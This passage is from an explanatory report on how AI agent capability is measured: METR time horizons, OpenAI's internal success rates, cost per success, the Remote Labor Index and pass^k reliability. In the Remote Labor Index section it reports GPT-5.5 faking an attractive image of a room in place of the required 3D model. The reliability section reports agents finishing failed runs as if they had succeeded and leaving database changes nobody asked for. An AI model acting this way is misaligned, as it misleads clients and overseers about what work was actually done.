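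Todd's distinction between level and growth is right, and it makes the size of the gap less informative than it looks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 6.7 times in two years, so a skill two years behind would have a horizon about a hundred times shorter. The same data therefore fit both a critic's description of a hundredfold weakness and Todd's description of a two-year delay. They disagree about whether the weaker skills are growing at the same rate, and METR's two ratings a year apart are too coarse to settle that.

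### Other domains, messier tasks and human reviewers

METR had already tested in several ways whether its results applied outside tidy software tasks. In July 2025 it compared time horizons across domains, using nine existing benchmarks that covered school and competition mathematics, science questions, programming contests, computer use, video, robotics and Tesla's driver-assistance software. Some benchmarks included data on how long the tasks took humans, and METR estimated the times for the rest. For several benchmarks it had only overall scores or scores on groups of questions, so these horizons are rougher than those from its own task suite.

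The horizons for mathematics, science questions and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, and they doubled every two to six months. The horizons for visual computer use were much shorter but grew at a similar pace. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, doubling about once every 20 months. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Exponential growth therefore seems common, but its rate varies, and a horizon measured on software tasks is little help in estimating how long a task an agent can manage in an unrelated job.

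In the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues also measured how messy their tasks were. They listed 16 ways in which real work tends to be harder than a benchmark task and counted how many applied to each task in HCAST and RE-Bench. A task got a point, for example, if resources could run out, if the environment changed while the agent worked, if the agent had no way to check its own answer, or if it could make an irreversible mistake. The average task scored about three points, and none scored more than eight. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between nine and fifteen.

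Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, by about eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into messier and tidier halves, success rose at similar rates in both. The first result suggests that METR's horizons are too long for ordinary work, and the second suggests that ordinary work will follow the same trend with a delay. Neither result covers work as messy as writing a paper, because the suite had no such tasks.

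Timothy B. Lee describes the missing kind of work in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Real tasks are connected to other tasks, their goals shift as people learn more, and people disagree about whether someone did them well. This disagreement is a problem for any automatic scorer, which has to apply one fixed standard.

METR measured how much that standard matters in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and scored the results both with the projects' own tests and by careful human review. The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its changes could be merged as they stood. Even those that passed had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation, or code that didn't meet the project's standards. Fixing them would usually have taken a person less than half an hour, so the agent had still done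 useful work. With only 18 tasks and one older model, the 38% is imprecise, but the difference between the two ways of scoring is too large to be due to chance.

In a larger study in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for that, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests. The agents could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result applies to first drafts.

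Rejections reduce the horizon by a larger percentage than the share of work rejected. If an agent has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and reviewers reject 30% of its passing work at every task length, it has to pass the tests about 71% of the time to succeed half the time under review. Its success curve reaches that level at 2.6 hours, which is its horizon under review. If reviewers reject half, it has no 50% horizon, because even on the shortest tasks it succeeds at most half the time. With 30% rejected, the doubling time wouldn't change as long as the rejection rate and the slope stayed the same. It would be shorter if newer models wrote code that reviewers liked better.

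### OpenAI's record of its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in two parts, reports data on the tasks OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents every day, which are closer to ordinary work. In the method described in the September part, an AI agent acts as a classifier. It reads each session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person, and judges whether the coding agent succeeded. Success rates rose between January and July for several task lengths, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

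In the November part, OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate without intervention on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Performance varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

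A rate that doubles in seven months may not reflect rapid improvement, because researchers choose the tasks and may choose different kinds in October than in March. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on hard coding tasks. If a tenth of the tasks are monitoring, its average is 30%. If researchers learn what the agent is good at and monitoring grows to four-tenths of the tasks, the average rises to 47% with no improvement in the agent. According to OpenAI's September data, the mix did change after January. Researchers used agents more for every kind of work, and the notable increases included monitoring and technical help.

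The selection could also hide improvement. Researchers trust more capable agents with harder work, and OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. A two-to-four-hour task in October may therefore be harder than one of the same length in March. To separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on a fixed sample of requests. Like a benchmark, that sample would soon stop resembling what researchers ask for.

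The September analysis also left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 sessions and fails in 35, and the classifier can't determine the outcome of the other 35. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Work with unclear outcomes is likely to be the open-ended work that METR found hard for models, so leaving it out probably makes agents look better than they are.

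#### How large the gap is

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares horizons at 80% success. Where METR has no measurement, he infers one from a model's combined score on other benchmarks. For the same models, he finds that the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as a similar figure from Google. For the best models on September 1, he infers a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal horizon.

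Naam is right that someone planning to use agents for research shouldn't rely on METR's horizon as a description of what they can delegate. But the 80% level makes the gap between the two look especially large. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, while some of a researcher's requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Suppose 15% of requests are like that. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6, this shortens its 80% horizon to a tenth of what it would be if every request could be completed, while its 50% horizon falls by a little under half.

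At the 50% level the gap is smaller. If a success rate of 46% applies to tasks of about 2.8 hours, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, a slope of 0.6 gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is about 18 times as long. Part of this gap may come from differences in familiarity with the code. METR times newcomers to a project, who on some tasks took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a researcher who knows the code would take, a task it puts at two hours might take METR's baseliners 10 to 36 hours. That could explain much of the gap even if the tasks are equally hard.

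Naam's second claim, based on the 80% horizon between June and October, is that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply. The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% suggests faster growth. With a slope of 0.6, it implies that the horizon grew almost sixfold in seven months, doubling every 2.8 months. With a slope of 1, the doubling time is 4.6 months. Both are close to METR's range. The 80% horizon can grow more slowly than this estimate if agents improve at long tasks but still fail a persistent share of short ones, which makes the success curve shallower. Like the rise in success rates, however, this estimate could result from a change in the mix of tasks. OpenAI's record is good evidence that agents still need help with a large share of real research tasks, but much weaker evidence of how fast that share is shrinking.

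### When a long project is many short tasks

Cotra argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that even on tidy software work, length may stop measuring difficulty once tasks take weeks. A one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is almost impossible to divide between people, because each step depends on everything the person has just learned. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep affecting one another. Several people can work on a month-long project at once, and they may do better if they first write down how the pieces fit together. Projects that take years of work nearly always have to be divided.

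Most software projects that take many months may therefore be, in her words, "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were completely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the project, others would carry out the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole.

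Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, and have converted a large game to run on a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra notes that the results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested. All of these jobs, however, had unusually precise specifications. When several agents write a compiler, for example, each can test its own part on thousands of existing programs whose correct behaviour is known.

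Her argument depends heavily on the word "consistently." A six-month project of about 960 hours contains twelve 80-hour pieces. If an agent gets each piece right half the time and nobody checks them, all twelve are right about once in 4,000 projects. At 99% per piece, the project succeeds 89% of the time. If a reliable test identifies the failed pieces and each retry has an even chance of success, the agent needs only about 24 attempts to complete all twelve. Dividing a project up therefore helps most when each piece is easy to verify.

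Cotra herself thinks full decomposition probably won't work. People on well-organised projects still benefit from understanding the larger purpose, which task lists don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that people could do without this understanding might take two months. Most of the project's difficulty would then lie in those two months of work, which can't be divided in the same way. She thinks agents may still get surprisingly far, because they are cheap and patient enough to write much more documentation than a human team would.

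METR doesn't count a list of separate maths problems, or a search for facts in a ten-million-word text, as one long task, but this rule excludes only work that is obviously easy to divide. A project that a team can divide only after two days of planning still counts as one, even though most of its hours go to separate pieces of work. TH2's longest tasks take five weeks, which is in the range where Cotra thinks such division becomes practical. An agent that completes one may have kept five weeks of connected work in order, or it may have divided the task well and then solved a series of one-day problems.

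Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring team time instead, which is the calendar time a large team of people would need. Suppose two projects would each take one person 960 hours. The first consists of twelve pieces that twelve people can do at the same time, so a team might finish it in a little over two weeks. In the second, every step depends on the result of the last, so extra people hardly help and it still takes about six months. The two projects have the same length under the ordinary time horizon, but the second is much harder when measured by team time. That is probably closer to the difference an agent with many copies would experience.

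Team time would be difficult to measure. METR struggled to pay for enough attempts by individuals, and a single attempt by a team of twelve would cost far more. The result would depend on the size of the team, how well its members knew one another and how good their manager was. It would also include waiting that requires no skill, such as three weeks for the result of a chemical test. People also lose time in meetings and handovers, and agents may avoid these losses or suffer even larger ones, so team time might not track difficulty for AI any better than individual time does.

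### What it costs to reach a horizon

The time horizon also doesn't account for the resources an agent uses. In a note on optimisation, METR (2026) acknowledges that the method doesn't fully specify how many tokens, experiments or calendar days an agent or a person may use. This matters little if agents stop making progress long before they have cost as much as a person, but much more if they keep making progress as they use more, because the horizon then depends on how much the tester lets them use.

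In a 2026 analysis based on METR's data, Toby Ord divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours the task would take a person, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage. If a model costs $10 to run on a one-hour task, its rate is $10 an hour. If a later model with an eight-hour horizon costs $240 to run on an eight-hour task, its rate is $30 an hour. The later model can do longer tasks, but each hour of human work it replaces costs three times as much. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly rates for the best models at the limits of their abilities had been rising, and that some were close to human wages.

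He concludes that part of the growth in horizons came from spending more on each task, and that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend if this continues. The evidence covers few models, and the price of a given level of ability tends to fall after a model's release, so a horizon that costs too much today may be affordable a year later. But the horizon METR reports for a new model measures what it can do under METR's limits, which may be well above what a company would pay for.

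Failures and reviews raise the cost of each success. If a run costs $1,000 and checking the result takes $300 of a person's time, an agent that succeeds half the time costs $2,600 per success. At a 25% success rate, the cost is $5,200. A person paid $150 an hour would cost $6,000 for a 40-hour task, so the agent is cheaper in both cases, but the saving falls from $3,400 to $800. This assumes that retries succeed at the same rate as first attempts, which isn't true of tasks that an agent fails every time.

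An agent's success rate doesn't show how much was spent to achieve it, and large bills are already common at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher there, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI processing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen reported figures of up to $23,000. At $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the heaviest users spend as much on AI processing as many colleagues would cost. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than the prices it charges, and the spending includes agents that run in parallel.

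Two agents with the same completion rate can differ widely in how much time and memory they use. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, ran the agent systems OpenClaw and NanoBot on the same tasks. In the part of the study with detailed measurements, each fully completed 26% of 23 tasks, but OpenClaw took about three times as long on average and used 19 times as much memory at its peak.

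METR's alternative is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person starts to achieve more than an agent for the same money. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors told METR that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

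METR then ran six agents, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds of training time, and let them spend more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains turned out to be noise when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The agent with the highest horizon matched what a person could achieve for that amount, an improvement of about 1.2%, or one second of training time. METR thinks only about 70% of contributions from even the best models met the standard for inclusion in the project, so continuous scores need human review as well.

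The results explain why running an agent twice may not double its output. METR compares optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but finds few left on a second run. People start more slowly but keep finding more. On this account, agents do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones, until agents can reach every branch. After that, there is no budget at which people overtake agents, so the expenditure horizon no longer exists.

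An expenditure horizon depends on uncertain estimates of human costs. If an agent's progress stops at 1.2% and 1% of progress by a person really costs $5,000, the horizon doubles to $6,000 with no change in the agent. The method also needs a problem with a continuous score and steady progress. It covers only agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much they help a person who uses them well. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to expensive chips, so making the agent itself cheaper would save only a small part of the cost of this kind of research.

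## The Remote Labor Index and the share of paid projects completed

METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal success rates mostly concern software and AI research. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a wider range of paid work, such as animating an advertisement, drawing a floor plan or arranging a song. It measures how often an agent finishes a whole project well enough for a client to accept it. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

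### Where the projects came from

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 240 projects built by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where the freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers submitted 550 projects, and the benchmark includes about 200 of them. Most of the benchmark's other projects came from people who had put their work online and gave permission to use it.

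Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and a freelancer's finished work. In one, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a recorded voice-over. In another, the client wants a 3D model of some earbuds and five short animations of their features, based on a few photographs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the earbuds project took the freelancer 60 hours.

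The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. More than half of the projects took over eight hours, compared with 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite. The averages are much higher than the medians, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large (up to 450 hours and $22,500). The freelancers reported the times and prices themselves, but the two are closely correlated (0.785 on logarithmic scales), so the times are probably not wildly wrong.

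An agent gets the brief, the input files, a list of file formats that the judges can open, and an instruction not to ask questions. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

### How judges decide

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. Each judge chooses one of three ratings:

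1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the same standard and is better overall.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design. The judges hold the agent to the standard of the freelancer's actual deliverable, so they overlook a minor omission if the freelancer made a similar one.

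The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The follow-up checks give better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every project the judges passed, and they rechecked 50 random comparisons without finding any work that had been wrongly rejected. With only 50 checks, the rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

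Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it to match human judgments of older models. On two newer models, it passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. This may be because AI agents are still weak at using the design software needed to check some projects. For a bathroom redesign, for example, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, which a judge can notice only by opening the model in design software.

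### Elo, dollars earned and autoflation

The automation rate hardly separates agents that fail nearly every project, so Mazeika and colleagues also calculate an Elo score, a rating best known from chess. Judges compare two agents' attempts at a project and choose the one closer to acceptable, or the better one if both are acceptable. The professionals' score is fixed at 1,000, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. In the original results, the agent Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. Judges should therefore prefer Manus about 64% of the time, although both agents failed at least 97% of the projects.

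Dollars earned is the total price of the projects an agent completes. Manus completed six projects worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the benchmark's total value of $143,991. That percentage is about half its automation rate, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

Autoflation is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects, if clients use the cheapest successful method for each one:

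$$1-\frac{\sum \min(H, A)}{\sum H}.$$

Here $H$ is the freelancer's price for a project and $A$ is the cost of the cheapest agent that completed it, or infinity if none did. Suppose there are two projects, priced at $200 and $800, and an agent completes only the first, for $10. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $810, so autoflation is 19%, while the automation rate is 50%. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page also defines cost savings as the average percentage saved per project, which would be 47.5% in this example. Neither autoflation nor cost savings includes failed attempts or the time a client spends checking the work.

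### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scale AI doesn't publish confidence intervals for the automation rate, but readers can calculate rough ones because the published scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240.

| Results published | Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–7% |
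| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4–10% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 14–23% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 17–27% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

In the first tests, Mazeika and colleagues set computer-use agents a standard time limit of one hour for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average. They capped spending at $30 a project, but the average attempt cost $2.34. About 18% of deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Brand and Burnham think the tests probably understated what the models could do, partly because the computers came with little of the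 software that designers use.

The Center for AI Safety gave agents far more help for the July results, described in its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics chip. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its prices were higher. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. Scale AI's human judges then scored the results. The first figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

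The increase up to July therefore comes from both better models and a better set-up. An earlier upgrade to the software and time limit seems to have made little difference, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after it. But that upgrade didn't include the reviewing agent or the July budgets. Running an older model in the July set-up would show how much the agent and budgets contributed.

The November scores come from Anthropic, which announced its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table on the *Claude Fable 5.2* product page shows that Fable 5.2 ran at "high effort", a setting for how much the model reasons, and the other models ran at their highest available effort. The page cites the model's system card for the methods. The choice of set-up and judges can change scores by a large factor, so comparisons between the July and November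 results are approximate.

Progress looks much faster after July, at about 6 percentage points a month compared with less than 2 before. Part of the difference comes from the percentage scale, on which the same improvement produces small gains near zero and large ones near the middle. On the scale of the Rasch model, the best score rose by about 0.25 units a month before July and 0.33 afterwards. Even this modest acceleration depends on one model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the best November score would have been 21.3%, and the best score would have risen by about 0.09 units a month after July. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects, and says it can make animations and educational videos with sound. The benchmark includes a lot of this kind of work, which may explain why Fable 5.2 scored so far above the other models.

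### Why longer projects aren't harder

In the July results, the agents' success rates rose slightly, if anything, as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety concludes that a time horizon doesn't suit this kind of data. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional can transcribe quickly, but may take only minutes to make a piece of digital art that would take a person hours.

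The 50% horizon is useless when an agent's success rate is the same at every project length. An agent that passes 41% of projects at every length has no 50% horizon, because its success rate never reaches 50%. If a slightly better agent passes 51% at every length, its horizon is longer than the longest project. The automation rate differs by ten percentage points between the two agents.

Length may still matter within one kind of work, despite the flat curve. A 60-hour animation may well be harder for an agent than a 6-hour one, but this can fail to show in the curve if the longer projects more often involve skills that agents already have. Errors in the freelancers' reported times would also flatten the curve. But a decline as steep as the one in METR's software tasks would still be hard to miss. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that passes 25% of three-hour projects would pass only 5% of 60-hour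 ones.

### Near misses and the cost of checking

A project that needs one more hour of work counts as a failure, just as an empty file does. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and a client wouldn't have accepted it as finished. If a jewellery designer could fix the prongs in an hour, the agent would have saved most of the work and still scored zero. METR's reviewers found a similar problem with code that needed only minor repairs. Some failures are worthless to the client, though, such as a faked picture of a bathroom when the client needs the 3D model.

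The automation rate also leaves out the time a client would spend checking whether the work is acceptable. The judges in the original study took 11 minutes on average, but they could stop at the first serious flaw and could compare the work with the professional's version, which a real client would not have.

Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer only if the agent fails. If the run costs $100 and an hour of checking costs $50, the attempt pays off on average when

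$$\text{freelancer's price} > \frac{\$150}{\text{success rate}}.$$

At a 2.5% success rate, trying an AI agent first is worthwhile only for projects that cost more than $6,000. The threshold falls to about $950 at a 15.8% success rate and $363 at 41.3%. The median project in the benchmark costs $200, so even at 41.3%, clients would do better to hire a freelancer from the start for more than half of the projects. Cheaper runs or quicker checks would lower these thresholds.

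### Which work counts

Like OpenAI's internal success rates, the automation rate depends on the mix of work. The final benchmark covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and includes a lot of video, 3D modelling, graphic design and audio. Some exclusions lower the automation rate. For example, Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving out client conversations and teamwork probably raises the rate. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do 41.3% of remote work.

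Freelance projects are also unusually self-contained. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including Fable 5.2, met the group's standard for an employee.

### How GDPval differs

OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI work with that of professionals, but most of its tasks involve research and writing. Experts wrote its 1,320 tasks for the benchmark. The tasks cover 44 occupations and take people about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote for a customer.

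In GDPval, expert judges compare an AI's work product with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. In February 2026, when the best score on RLI was about 4%, Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of GDPval comparisons and tied another 14%.

Differences in the judging rules probably don't explain this gap, because RLI's rule is more lenient. Work that is acceptable but slightly less polished than the professional's can pass on RLI but would probably lose on GDPval. The kind of work matters more, because models handle text and spreadsheets much better than video and 3D design.

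A win on GDPval means that an expert preferred the AI's version, but a client still might not be able to use it. For example, if two price quotes both contain errors, the better one still wins. Like other percentage scores, the win rate can also give a loss caused by an awkward layout the same weight as one caused by a price ten times too low.

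## Repeated runs, pass^k and the Princeton reliability profile

The Remote Labor Index counts one attempt at each project, so it doesn't show whether an agent would succeed on a second attempt at the same brief. Pass^k measures this kind of consistency as the probability of success on all of $k$ attempts at a task. On a 2026 benchmark of business requests such as refunds and insurance claims, the best model passed 67% of its runs but passed all 20 runs on only 48% of the tasks. A group at Princeton University measures reliability more broadly and found that it rose much less than accuracy between early 2024 and mid-2026. The group's scoring method may account for part of this difference, and some newer models are far more consistent than their predecessors.

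### One success or k successes

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k together with a benchmark of customer-service tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. The agent, also a language model, talks to the customer, looks up and changes records, and must follow the shop's written policy. A program compares the final database with the only correct one and checks that the agent told the customer what they needed to know. The customer has the same instructions in every run, but the conversations differ because both models vary their wording.

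If an agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, it succeeds on $k$ independent runs with probability $p_i^k$. Pass^k for a benchmark of $M$ tasks is the average:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k.$$

Coding benchmarks more often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p_i)^k$ for task $i$. Pass@k suits work where a test can easily pick out a successful attempt, while pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect, such as paying a refund.

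Two agents with the same average can differ enormously on both:

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |

For an average success rate $a$, pass^k lies between $a^k$ and $a$. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the retail tasks, it averaged about 61% and its pass^8 was about 25%. An agent with a 61% chance of success on each task would have had a pass^8 of about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

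If a failure loses nine times what a success gains, an agent needs a 90% success rate to break even, so neither agent in the table is worth using on every task. Both would have the same expected loss, because it depends only on the average success rate. But an owner who can choose the tasks can run the consistent agent once on each to find the fifth that it fails, withhold those and profit from the rest. Consistency also helps when a single failure spoils a whole series of repeated runs.

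### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Nobody knows the true $p_i$, so testers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. Yao and colleagues give these estimates for a single task:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The pass^k estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. Eight runs, for example, form 28 pairs. If an agent succeeds in six of the eight, both runs succeed in 15 pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Both runs fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96.

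The obvious shortcut, $(c/n)^k$, gives 0.56 for pass^2, but it is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the shortcut can draw the same run more than once and count each draw as a new test. The error can be large when $k$ is large. For an agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs, the shortcut gives 0.36 for pass^20, while the unbiased estimate is zero.

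Raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power $k$ is a worse shortcut. For the agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks, this would give a pass^8 of 17% instead of the correct 80%. Testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

As in METR's data, extra runs are a poor substitute for extra tasks. If $N$ is the number of runs per task, the variance of the average success rate is

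$$\frac{\tau^2 + q/N}{M},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and $q$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Extra runs shrink only $q/N$. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which makes the result look three times as precise as it is. In theory, raising the number of runs from 20 to 100 in their set-up lowers the standard error only from 6.8 to 6.5 points.

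Even after 20 successes in 20 runs, an agent's true success rate on a task could still be as low as 86%.

### How consistent the models of 2026 are

The most detailed recent data come from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. An agent passes only if the company's database ends up with every required change and no others.

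| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

(These counts are stricter than the paper's own pass^20 figures, which use the shortcut formula. It gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.6%, though the model passed all 20 runs on only 25.2% of the tasks.)

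GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ in much the same way as the two hypothetical agents that both average 80%. Their average success rates are within a percentage point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra passed every run on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, so at most 31 are impossible. At least 116 of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved are therefore solvable, but running GPT-6 Astra again would probably not have helped with most of them.

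Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 94% may overstate how much retries would help a company, because the benchmark restores the database before each run and a company may not be able to. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent changed at least one record and then finished normally, as if it had completed the task. In 43%, it left a change that the task didn't call for. A company might not notice that the first attempt had failed, and if it did, a second attempt would start from the altered database.

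Some of the variation comes from the simulated customers. AI judges flagged 6% of the customers' follow-up messages as making claims that their instructions didn't support, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. These unsupported claims can't explain the largest differences between models. The judges flagged about 2% of messages in Claude Opus 5's conversations and about 2% in Qwen3.8-27B's, yet Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 241 tasks, while Qwen3.8-27B did so on 38.

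Other benchmarks have similar gaps even with fewer runs. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1% on 17 tasks. The highest pass^3, 78.8%, came from the same model in a different harness. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, pass^3 scores were a third to a half of pass@3 scores. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of 50 tasks. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. When repeated, tasks with a recorded pass tended to do worse and tasks with a recorded failure tended to do better. These changes cancelled out in the average, so the overall score stayed stable even though individual results changed.

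Pass^k is also an average over tasks and can hide changes in the same way. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. On the 104 bank-support tasks in Thinkingbox, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but it did better on 69 tasks and worse on 28. The update could have hurt a company that relied on the model for one of those 28. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests on individual tasks, which can detect such setbacks.

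### Princeton's four dimensions and twelve metrics

Pass^k treats every run as a repeat of the same request under the same conditions. Customers phrase requests differently, though, and tools break. It also matters whether an agent can tell when it has probably failed, and how much damage it does. Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering and defined twelve metrics between 0 and 1:

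| Dimension | Metric | How to calculate it |
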